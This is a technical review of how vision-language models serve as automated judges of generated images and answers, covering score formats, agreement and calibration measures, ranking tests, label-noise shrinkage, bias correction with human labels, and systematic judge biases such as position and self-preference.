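| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's score was within about three percentage points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That error is far larger than the gains of two or three points that papers on new generators typically report. GenEval also ranked Gemini behind both Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people ranked it first. In one correct image by Bagel, the detector mislabeled a toothbrush as a bird, probably because the toothbrush was against the sky and the objects against the sky in the detector's training photographs were mostly birds.

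GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). Its score, Soft-TIFA, combines the separate questions of TIFA with the probabilities of VQAScore. A template produces one question per atom, and the VLM, by default Qwen3-VL, gives a probability $p_i$ for each correct answer. Soft-TIFA then averages the $N$ probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

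The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the fraction of atoms the image gets right, and the geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt. If the VLM gives the three correct atoms of the cup image a probability of 0.95 each and the two wrong colours 0.05 each, the arithmetic mean is 0.59, close to the 3 out of 5 from counting answers, but the geometric mean is 0.29.

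Even the geometric mean can stay high when an image fails one atom of a long prompt. If nine atoms out of ten have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.05, the geometric mean is still 0.71. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6% on the geometric mean when people accepted only 31.0% of its images as fully correct. Its arithmetic mean (82.8%) was close to the share of single atoms that people accepted (84.4%).

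Kamath and colleagues calculated how often an image that people had accepted outscored one they had rejected. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, the figure was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore scored slightly higher than Soft-TIFA (91.2% against 90.6%). The Qwen3-VL result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that one question about the whole description worked better than many small ones. In their comparison, language models wrote the small questions, and only the final answers counted. Soft-TIFA's questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so they cover everything in the prompt, and its use of probabilities preserves the VLM's uncertainty. Some of this advantage may disappear with free-form user requests, which have no template.

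Replacing the object detector with a VLM doesn't end the drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of Qwen models, and each agreed less with people on images from generators released after it. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because a question about one atom depends less on how the whole image looks, but they expect that it could also drift over a longer period. Its accuracy also depends on how well the VLM recognizes each concept. For verbs such as "chasing", it gave the four strongest generators an average score of 31.4%, compared with 65.0% from people.

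Soft-TIFA was still in use in November 2026. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports a Soft-TIFA score from Qwen3-VL and a second score from another VLM, InternVL3.5, which answers the same questions. A rise in both scores is less likely to come from mistakes specific to one model, though two models can share a mistake. InternVL3.5 also answers four yes-or-no questions about visual styles that the prompt did not request, which partly covers the gap that lets the elephant through.

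### What a training procedure receives

Researchers have trained generators on scores like these, and the format of the score determines what information training can use. CLIPScore, VQAScore and Soft-TIFA give continuous numbers. If the VLM's weights are available, a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score and pass this back to the generator. As the cup turns from blue through purple to red, the probability of "yes" can rise gradually, so partial progress raises the score. CLIPScore hardly depends on which object has which colour, so most of its variation will come from other changes to the image.

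TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph score an image by the fraction of questions answered correctly. Five questions allow only six possible scores, and the score changes only when an answer flips, so turning the cup purple may not raise it. The program can still generate several images for one request and reinforce those with the higher fractions, unless they all get the same score, such as 3 out of 5. VIEScore has the same problem whenever the model gives every image the same rating.

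A pairwise judge ranks two images without measuring how much better one is than the other. For some purposes a ranking is enough. Lin improved the output of DALL-E 3 by generating three images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest VQAScore. This selection uses only the ranking of the images, so the bunching of CLIPScore's values would do no harm here as long as the best image still scored highest.

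Speed also matters because training may need millions of judgements. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute with CLIPScore on a single consumer graphics card. TIFA, with the VLM that Hu and colleagues recommended, took 1.6 seconds per image, or fewer than 40 a minute.

The choice of average affects how much each correction raises a continuous score. With the probabilities assumed above for the cup image, correcting one colour raises Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean from 0.59 to 0.77, and correcting the other raises it to 0.95. The geometric mean goes from 0.29 to 0.53 and then to 0.95, so the second correction raises it almost twice as much as the first. VQAScore might stay near zero until both colours are right, which leaves very little training signal for a generator that never gets both right.

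## Testing a judge against known labels

A judge's score can have the right format and still be wrong, so the usual check is to run the judge on images that already have reference labels. Reliability can mean that the judge labels single images correctly, agrees with people more often than chance, states a confidence that matches its success rate, or ranks competing systems in the right order. A judge that is reliable in one of these ways may not be reliable in the others.

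### Labels, agreement, confidence and order

Accuracy can look high simply because one value is common, as with the earrings. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if the judge gave the same mix of answers at random. Suppose 10 of 100 clips show glasses. A judge that finds five of them and wrongly reports glasses in three other clips is 92% accurate and has a kappa of 0.51. Always answering "no" would be 90% accurate but give a kappa of 0.

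Kappa can vary a lot between judges doing the same task. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four VLMs with expert labels on 2,400 outputs from nine image generators. Kappa was 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.72 for InternVL3-8B, 0.62 for Llama 3.2 and only 0.47 for LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model built for judging.

For ratings, researchers often report a correlation instead. A judge that rates every image one point too high correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same rating they do. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges of text. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

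A judge can also rank images poorly even when its average error is small. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), four people and several VLMs rated 200 edited images. On visual plausibility, the chosen judge was off by 0.27 points on average, but its rank correlation with people was 0.41. On whether the edit followed the instruction, its average error was larger, at 0.48 points, but its correlation was 0.84. Most of the images probably looked about equally plausible, so any rating near the average was nearly right, but the small differences between images were hard to rank.

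A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, of the images it gives an 80% probability of matching the request, 80% do match. Halving all its probabilities would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking of the images unchanged. A judge that answers "70%" for every image is calibrated if 70% of them match, but it can't distinguish the images that match from those that don't. Calibration matters for scores such as Soft-TIFA, whose arithmetic mean estimates the fraction of correct details only if the judge's probabilities are accurate in this sense.

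### Ranking six models

A benchmark's ranking of systems may matter more than any single label. Barami and colleagues tested whether a VLM would rank six video models by disentanglement in the same order as a ranking based on the reference labels. They used Sprites, which shows animated cartoon figures, and 3D Shapes, which shows simple coloured solids in a room. Both datasets are computer-generated, so the true value of every factor is known.

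They averaged four scores:

- M-Swap scores the test of keeping one factor's latent numbers and changing all the others.
- DCI-M measures whether each group of latent numbers carries information about only one factor.
- DCI-C measures whether the information about each factor sits in only a few latent numbers.
- DCI-E measures how accurately a predictor can recover the factors from the latent numbers.

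The table gives the averages, recalculated from the published scores, with each model's rank in brackets. All six models have an encoder and a decoder and differ mainly in how they constrain the latent numbers. SSM-SKD is Barami and colleagues' own model.

| Model | Sprites, reference labels | Sprites, VLM | 3D Shapes, reference labels | 3D Shapes, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM-SKD | 0.940 (1) | 0.670 (1) | 0.955 (1) | 0.720 (1) |
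| MGP-VAE | 0.775 (2) | 0.565 (2) | 0.495 (6) | 0.418 (6) |
| Sparse-AE | 0.673 (3) | 0.533 (3) | 0.855 (3) | 0.598 (4) |
| SKD | 0.620 (4) | 0.520 (4) | 0.560 (5) | 0.623 (3) |
| β-VAE | 0.515 (5) | 0.445 (5) | 0.760 (4) | 0.558 (5) |
| VAE | 0.500 (6) | 0.440 (6) | 0.933 (2) | 0.700 (2) |

On Sprites, the models rank in the same order with both sets of labels, although the last two differ by only 0.005 with the VLM, which could be a rounding error. On 3D Shapes, SKD moves from fifth to third. The rank correlation there is 0.83, or 0.6 for M-Swap alone.

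Barami and colleagues describe the result as "an almost perfect alignment", which fits Sprites but is too generous for 3D Shapes. On 3D Shapes, the VLM put SKD ahead of Sparse-AE, even though Sparse-AE is better by almost 0.30 with the reference labels. It correctly put SSM-SKD ahead of VAE, where the gap is only 0.02, so its errors weren't simply a matter of confusing models of similar quality.

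With only six models, the test can show little more than that the VLM's ranking is better than random. A random order has a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly, about a 3% chance of reaching a correlation of at least 0.83, and about a 12% chance of reaching at least 0.6. A conventional 95% interval around 0.83, which is crude for so few models, runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.98. The test also used clean synthetic videos. Barami and colleagues could not repeat it on the face videos, where reference labels are missing and even their best model failed.

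The scores changed much more than the ranking. SSM-SKD's M-Swap score on Sprites fell from 0.94 with reference labels to 0.76 with the VLM, and its DCI-M score fell from 0.89 to 0.43. Anyone who read the VLM's scores as absolute measurements would conclude that SSM-SKD separates the factors poorly, when it is close to solving the task.

### Why the scores shrink

Random labelling errors are enough to produce this kind of shrinkage. Suppose a video model should keep a figure's hair colour and does so in a share $p$ of its outputs. The judge labels a share $a$ of outputs correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other $K-1$ colours. When the colour is right, the judge reports a match with probability $a$. When it is wrong, the judge reports a match only if it makes an error and happens to pick the intended colour from the $K-1$ incorrect answers. The reported match rate is therefore

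$$r = a\,p + \frac{(1-a)(1-p)}{K-1}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and the six hair colours of Sprites, this becomes $r = 0.04 + 0.76p$. A model that keeps the colour 90% of the time scores 0.72, and one that keeps it 40% of the time scores 0.34. The true gap of 0.50 shrinks to 0.38 in the scores. In general, the errors multiply the gap by $(aK-1)/(K-1)$.

A match rate of $1/K$, the rate of a random match, stays the same, and all other rates move towards it. This lowers the model's score for the factor that should be kept but raises it for the factors that should have changed. If one of those factors still matches the original in half the outputs, the judge's measured rate is only 42%, so the model looks less entangled than it is.

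The formula doesn't cover the DCI scores, which come from predictors trained on the labels of the original clips. Wrong labels probably lower DCI-M by making the predictors rely on latent numbers that have nothing to do with the factor. But on 3D Shapes, all three of SKD's DCI scores rose, with DCI-E going from 0.58 to 0.76, which lifted SKD to third place. The scores may have risen because the VLM merged some of the ten hues into broader colours that are easier to predict, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

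### When the order survives

For a single factor, shrinkage does not change the order of the models as long as the judge is equally accurate on all of them and better than chance. With six possible values, a judge that mislabels 60% of the clips would then still rank the models correctly, given enough clips. The measured gaps would be 28% of the true ones, so detecting the same difference would take roughly 13 times as many clips as with a perfect judge.

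The judge can rank models in the wrong order if its accuracy differs between them. Suppose one model keeps the hair colour in 80% of its outputs but produces blurry video, on which the judge is only 60% accurate. A second model keeps it in 70% but produces sharp video, on which the judge is 80% accurate. The first scores 0.50 and the second 0.57, so the model that keeps the hair colour less often ranks higher. This is a realistic concern because most current disentanglement models build on variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry output, as Barami and colleagues note.

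Averaging over several factors can also change how models rank, even if the judge is equally accurate on every model. Suppose one model keeps glasses in 90% of its outputs and shirt colour in 50%, while another keeps glasses in 60% and shirt colour in 90%. The second has the higher true average (0.75 against 0.70). But with GPT-4o's accuracies on the face videos, 0.99 for glasses and 0.63 for shirt colour, the first would have the higher reported average (0.61 against 0.58). The judge's errors shrink differences in shirt colour much more than differences in glasses, so shirt colour effectively counts for less in the average.

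Something like this seems to have happened on 3D Shapes. With the reference labels, MGP-VAE had a slightly higher M-Swap score than β-VAE (0.76 against 0.72). With the VLM, MGP-VAE fell to 0.54 and β-VAE only to 0.69. Uniform shrinkage would have kept MGP-VAE ahead. The VLM may have been less accurate on MGP-VAE's outputs, or on the factors that MGP-VAE handled well. Its labels may also have led to a worse choice of which latent numbers to swap.

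There is some direct evidence that judges treat models unequally. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge whether the verbs that several models predicted for 100 images were correct. Both judges accepted too many verbs, and their judgements varied substantially depending on which model had produced the verbs.

### Swapping one judge for another

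*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a larger ranking test on text. It uses 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between replies from two anonymous chatbots. Five language models judged the same pairs of replies, and Han and Kim compared the resulting rankings of nine chatbots with the ranking from the human votes.

Agreement on single comparisons was low for every judge, with a median kappa of 0.22, partly because each comparison had only one person's vote, which is a noisy reference. The judges' rankings of the systems varied from very good to almost useless. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half, was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku's kappa was only 0.27, so a judge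 can disagree with people on many single comparisons and still rank the systems well.

Collecting more judgements doesn't correct a judge whose preferences differ from people's. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots in which people clearly preferred one. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably identified the preferred chatbot in 22 pairs after only 25 comparisons. Luna failed to identify it reliably in 16 pairs, even with all the available comparisons, up to 100 per pair. Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal the problem either, because Luna gave the same verdict three times in a row on 81% of repeated comparisons.

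Without human labels, a judge can be checked against a second judge. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) found that GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL-8B ranked image editors similarly. This makes it less likely that the ranking reflects a quirk of one model, but both judges could still disagree with people. In Han and Kim's study, requiring a second judge from another company to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, and combining Luna with either Haiku or Flash-Lite left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite brought no gain because each reached only one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one.

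### Predicting accuracy before use

Robbins and colleagues try to predict from a written description alone how well a contrastive model will recognise a category. Their method generates test images instead of collecting them. For "brown hair", GPT-4o would write varied captions and an image generator would make twenty pictures from them. The same process would make pictures of related categories such as "grey hair".

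The method then checks whether the model's image and text embeddings are consistent with each other. Let $I_{i,k}$ be the embedding of the $k$-th picture of category $i$, $\bar{I}_j$ the average embedding of the pictures of category $j$, and $T_i$ and $T_j$ the embeddings of the two names. The consistency score is

$$s_k = \min_{j \neq i} \cos\!\left(I_{i,k} - \bar{I}_j,\; T_i - T_j\right)$$

If the model represents both hair colours well, the step from grey-haired pictures to a brown-haired one should point the same way as the step from the words "grey hair" to "brown hair". The minimum picks out the most confusing alternative. Because the formula compares differences, it still works when images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space. Robbins and colleagues average its value over the pictures and add a second measure, which is higher for pictures that lie close to their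 own category and far from the nearest other one.

They tested the combined score on ten labelled datasets. The score's rank correlation with CLIP's true accuracy on each category was 0.79 for car models and 0.77 for bird species, but 0.25 for both dishes of food and ObjectNet, a set of household objects in odd positions. A version that used written descriptions instead of pictures did worse on most datasets. Measuring CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures worked about as well as the combined score, with a higher correlation on five datasets, a lower one on four and a tie on ObjectNet. The pictures therefore seem to matter more than the extra formulas.

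The method failed when the generated images didn't resemble the real ones. For the Tornado, a military aircraft, the generator drew storms. ObjectNet's photographs show things like a small rocking chair lying sideways on a bed, while the generated rocking chairs were ordinary. Face videos could cause the same problem, because a generator asked for brown hair will probably produce clear portraits rather than small, compressed frames from an interview. Checking the generated images and rewriting the captions helps. But Robbins and colleagues tested only CLIP and two models of similar design, so their results don't show whether the method would work for a generative VLM such as GPT-4o.

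### Correcting a score with a few human labels

A small number of human labels can correct the judge's score directly. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge labels all $N$ outputs of a model, people label a random sample of $n$ of them, and the average difference between the two on the sample is added to the judge's result. If $J$ and $H$ are 1 when the judge or the person reports a match and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

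$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

Suppose a video model keeps the hair colour in 70% of 10,000 outputs, and the judge is 80% accurate with six possible colours. The judge's labels give a figure of 57%. In a random sample of 200 outputs, people will find about 13 percentage points more matches than the judge does, and adding this difference to the 57% gives 70%. This correction assumes that the human labels are right, but unlike inverting the shrinkage formula, it doesn't require the errors to be spread evenly or the judge's accuracy to be known.

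Adding the judge's labels can make the estimate more precise. With 200 human labels alone, the 95% margin of error would be about 6.4 percentage points. Combining them with the judge's labels reduces it to 5.2, about the same as having 300 human labels. A judge with 95% accuracy would reduce it to 2.8, equivalent to about 1,000 human labels. With 60% accuracy, the margin would grow to 6.8, and it would be better to give the judge's labels less weight or leave them out. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, using it with bias correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

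The labeled sample must come from the outputs of the model being scored. Two hundred labels on one model's sharp videos can't be used to estimate the judge's errors on another model's blurry ones, so a fair comparison of six models needs six samples. Further training changes a model's outputs, so the old correction may no longer apply.

### Agreement with people on current benchmarks

Judge benchmarks usually consist of pairwise choices. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared many judges. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the image people preferred, so guessing would score 50. MMRB2 is Multimodal RewardBench 2. GenAI-Bench here is a collection of about 1,700 pairs, not the benchmark of the same name by Lin and colleagues.

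| Judge | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | 70.9 | 81.0 |

The best general model disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs in MMRB2. People score above 90%, partly because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which experts largely agreed. Newer models have come out since August and may do better.

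Kan and colleagues had noticed mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so for the verified column they kept only pairs on which three experts agreed with each other and with the original label. Every judge in the table scored about 9 to 11 points higher on these pairs. Some of the apparent errors were therefore errors in the labels, though the filter must also have removed pairs whose images were close in quality. The ranking of the judges depends on the benchmark. HPSv3, an older type of model trained on human preferences to output a single number, is last on MMRB2 but second on GenAI-Bench.

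Ranking more than two images is much harder. On a benchmark of image edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78.2% of pairs, 45.3% of groups of three and 14.9% of groups of four. Picking the best of four at random would be right 25% of the time, so the test evidently requires more than picking the best image. The drop is not surprising, because a judge that is right on 78.2% of pairs and makes independent errors would get all three comparisons among three images right only 48% of the time.

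Averages also hide large differences between kinds of request. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), the judges scored between 47% and 66% on image prompts from one source, WISE, while the top models reached 73% to 74% on prompts from another. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested a larger Qwen3-VL model, without further training, on six sets of yes-or-no questions about single images. They used macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight however common each is. The model scored 80 on one set about whether an image matches its text, 73 on spotting unsafe images, and 63 to 68 on how natural, rational and technically sound an image looks. On ImageReward, another set about matching text, it scored 55, compared with the 44 it would have scored by always answering "yes".

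Judges of written answers show even larger differences. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 3,712 pairs of answers to questions about images. The labels came from known correct answers and deliberately inserted errors, so the test measures correctness rather than agreement with human taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 64.8%. It caught 99% of inserted misreadings of the image, but when a correct answer without an explanation competed with a longer, incorrect one, it chose correctly only 23% of the time. That is far below chance, so the errors are systematic and averaging over more pairs won't remove them.

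A benchmark score also predicts performance less reliably on data unlike the benchmark's own. *Omni-RewardBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media, reports that its scores correlate with performance in later use at 0.94 on similar data and 0.72 on different data.

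## Systematic errors in the judgements

A systematic error repeats whenever the same conditions recur, so collecting more judgements does not remove it. Suppose a judge picks the first of two images whenever they are close in quality. Another thousand comparisons in the same order would only make the wrong result look more certain, but showing every pair in both orders would cancel most of the error. A remedy has to change the condition that causes the error, which researchers look for by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the verdicts change. Finding that condition matters even more in training, because the model being trained can exploit the error.

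### Details that have no name

VLMs are worse at matching visual details that have no common name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested this with pairs of photographs of the same kind of object, such as two bicycles. The model sees a point marked in the first photograph and must pick the matching point from four candidates in the second. Some points have a common name, such as the pedal, while others don't, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Qwen3-VL-8B, after reasoning in writing, was right on 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

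To check whether the unnamed points were simply harder to see, Shahgir and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the marked regions instead of using its written answer, and chose the candidate most similar to the reference point. In the best-performing layer, this method was right on 68.6% of the named points and 61.6% of the unnamed ones. The unnamed points were therefore somewhat harder to see, but more than half of the gap arose when the model turned its representations into a written answer.

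In tests with simple drawings, Qwen3-VL-8B matched familiar shapes such as stars and circles almost perfectly. It matched random squiggles 57.1% of the time when it answered directly and only 37.7% when it reasoned in writing first. Its representations were good enough to match 86.1% of them. Shahgir and colleagues found that when the model had no word for a shape, it wrote inaccurate descriptions that led to wrong matches.

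The evidence on faces is weaker, though it matters more for the interview clips. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly matched pictures of celebrities it could name 85.2% of the time and pictures of computer-generated strangers at most 65.7% of the time. When the pictures were matched by the model's internal representations instead, accuracy dropped almost as much, from 92.8% to 74.1%. Most of this model's difficulty with strangers therefore seems to come from its representations rather than from the missing names.

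Semantic factors have names by definition, so this weakness should have less effect on a tagger that labels glasses or hair colour. It is more serious for a judge that must confirm that an edit changed only the hair, because the exact line of a jaw or the pattern on a shirt has no ordinary name.

Training reduced the problem for the squiggles. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary noun for each squiggle, such as "cup" or "anchor", and its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0%. The same nouns raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B only from 30.5% to 50.5%. Training directly on 1,000 matching problems worked better for both models. Qwen3-VL-2B then reached 99.3% on similar squiggles. On mazes, which it had not trained on, it scored 99.4% for simple ones but only 62.8% for the most complex. The models can evidently learn to compare shapes without naming them, but their ordinary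 training doesn't teach them to do so reliably.

### Easy questions and shared mistakes

The best current models also make perceptual mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the 73% applies to this collection, not to everyday use.

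The prompts come in families of four related questions. When the five best models had to answer all four correctly, their average fell to 85.8%. This drop doesn't show that the errors are systematic, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get all four right 88.5% of the time, only slightly more often. The top five models also got at least one answer right in every family.

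*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) provides better evidence of systematic errors. It sorts 24 models' 8,573 wrong first attempts at 522 visual tasks into eleven causes. Perceptual causes account for 53% of the failures. The two most common causes are missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%). On the median task that at least five models failed, 80% of the failures had the same cause. A second judge may therefore miss the same cue as the first, which limits the protection it gives against perceptual errors.

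### Judging without looking

A judge can also fail to use what it is able to see in an image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question about an image and two written answers, and measured how often the judges picked the answer that people preferred, with and without the image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. None of the five other models in this test gained more than about four percentage points from having the image.

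This is a problem because the text alone is not enough to decide, and GPT-4o was wrong on at least a third of the pairs even with the image. Zou and colleagues traced many of the errors to informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the image does not show. People preferred the answer that gave no name, while the judge preferred one with an invented name. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replied that the image did not show the name.

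To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. GPT-4o judged correctly 85.3% of the time when people had also preferred that answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the other one. Difficult pairs can't explain the 26.3%, because a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right half the time. GPT-4o's gap of 59 points may be exaggerated because it also chose which answers counted as more informative, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-1.6 had gaps of 41 to 60 points.

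The benchmark's overall accuracy understates the problem, because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of its pairs. If such pairs made up half the benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%. A preference for long answers explains only part of the bias, since GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points when the answers were about equally long. The bias may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro so often chose a long wrong answer over a short correct one in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

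Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference text, then compare the original answers with that text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. The extra step roughly doubled the time per judgement in a test with another model. A simpler remedy has the judge write its own answer first and use that as the reference. This slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy because the model then rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

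These experiments are about written answers, so they don't show how a judge treats generated images. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested that more directly by having six small open models rate how well 173,810 generated portraits of fantasy characters matched long descriptions, and explain each rating. It counted a rating as unsupported if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the explanation confirmed less than 30% of the described details, with distinctive details weighted more heavily. The smallest model gave unsupported ratings 22.3% of the time. Some of these ratings may have been correct, since a portrait can deserve a high rating even when the explanation is brief. But the models differed greatly in how often they gave a low rating and justified it by pointing to missing details. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did so for 22.6% of the portraits and Qwen2-VL for 0.01%, although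 nobody had filtered the portraits for quality.

### The order of the images

Position bias is easier to test for, because the images can be reordered without changing them. If a judge outputs "image A" both before and after two images are swapped, it has chosen a different image each time, so its choice depended on position.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested VLM judges on graphic design. Professional designers compared posters, logos and similar work from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Six open VLMs then judged 4,320 pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of the verdicts chose the same position after the two designs were swapped. The paper counted each of these pairs as half right, which cancels any preference for a position. The judges still agreed with the majority of five designers only 51% to 54% of the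 time, when guessing would give 50%.

A judge that guessed at random each time, with no preference for either slot, would name the same slot in half of the pairs, so Gemma 3 27B's 44% is not by itself evidence of position bias. Rates well above 50% require a preference for a slot.

The same test on three sizes of Qwen3-VL suggests that larger models have less position bias but don't judge design any better. Position bias fell from 77.5% for the 4B model (four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) to 67.9% for the 8B and 46.3% for the 32B. Agreement with the designers was nearly the same for all three, at 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6%. Across the six judges, those with more position bias agreed with the designers more often on the pairs they decided consistently. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as stronger perception. A simpler explanation is that a judge with strong position bias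 decides consistently only when one design is clearly better, and those pairs are easier to judge.

Position bias was not the main obstacle in this study. HPSv2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3, rates each image separately and so can't have position bias, yet it agreed with the designers on only 54.3% of pairs. A small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. The task is also hard for people. The designers split three to two on 47% of pairs, and a single designer matched the majority on 74%.

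When a judge chooses which image a user receives, position bias can leave the user with a worse image. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had Qwen3-VL-4B choose the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts about scenes from ten countries. Each set appeared in three different orders. The judge chose the first image 48.8% of the time, whereas a judge with no position preference would have chosen it 27.8% of the time. Its choice changed with the order for 59.7% of the prompts. For "Chilean family lunch", it always picked the first image, so the user would have received an image that people rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on the order.

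In the original order, the images the model chose had an average rating of 0.770, compared with an expected 0.730 for random choice and 0.799 for choosing by CLIP similarity. Replacing the letters A to D with arbitrary codes did not remove the model's preference for the first image, and neither did a simpler answer format.

The larger Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image only 27.3% of the time, and its choices averaged about 0.83. Its choice still changed with the order for 43.0% of the prompts, but the changes no longer favoured the first slot. The 8B model did show position bias on the design pairs, naming the same slot after the swap in 67.9% of them. The designs were probably harder to tell apart, so the order could influence the choice more.

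Seo tried several remedies. Taking the majority choice over the three orders raised the 4B judge's average from 0.770 to 0.795 but took three times the compute. Keeping only unanimous choices raised it to 0.854 but left 60% of the prompts without an answer. The judge's original choices on those prompts were slightly worse than random, so the filter was worth using. With the 8B judge, the rejected choices were clearly better than random, so the same filter mostly discarded good choices.

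Requiring agreement with a second, weaker judge, SmolVLM2, made the selections worse. SmolVLM2 chose from the first two slots 93.3% of the time. On the 59 prompts where it agreed with the 4B judge, the chosen images were rated 0.060 lower than a random choice, because two judges that favour early slots can agree without either responding to the content. Explicit rubrics can reduce position bias.

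### A preference for certain models' output

A judge may give its own output high scores because it is biased or because the output is good. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced almost 1.3 million scores.

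Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to the captions of model $i$. Koyama and colleagues standardise these averages twice:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - m_j}{s_j}, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - \bar{a}_i}{t_i}$$

Here $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of judge $j$'s scores across the twelve caption writers, so the first step removes differences between judges in the average and spread of their scores. In the second step, $\bar{a}_i$ and $t_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the adjusted scores that model $i$ receives from the twelve judges. Subtracting $\bar{a}_i$ removes the judges' shared assessment of the model's captions. $b_{ij}$ is positive if judge $j$'s adjusted score for model $i$ is higher than the other judges' average.

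All twelve models favoured their own captions. With human captions for comparison, the self-preference score $b_{ii}$ was 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3. The score measures how far a judge differs from the others, not how much it inflates its own captions' ratings. If the other eleven judges nearly agree, a small difference can produce a large value. The method also treats any preference that all twelve judges share as quality.

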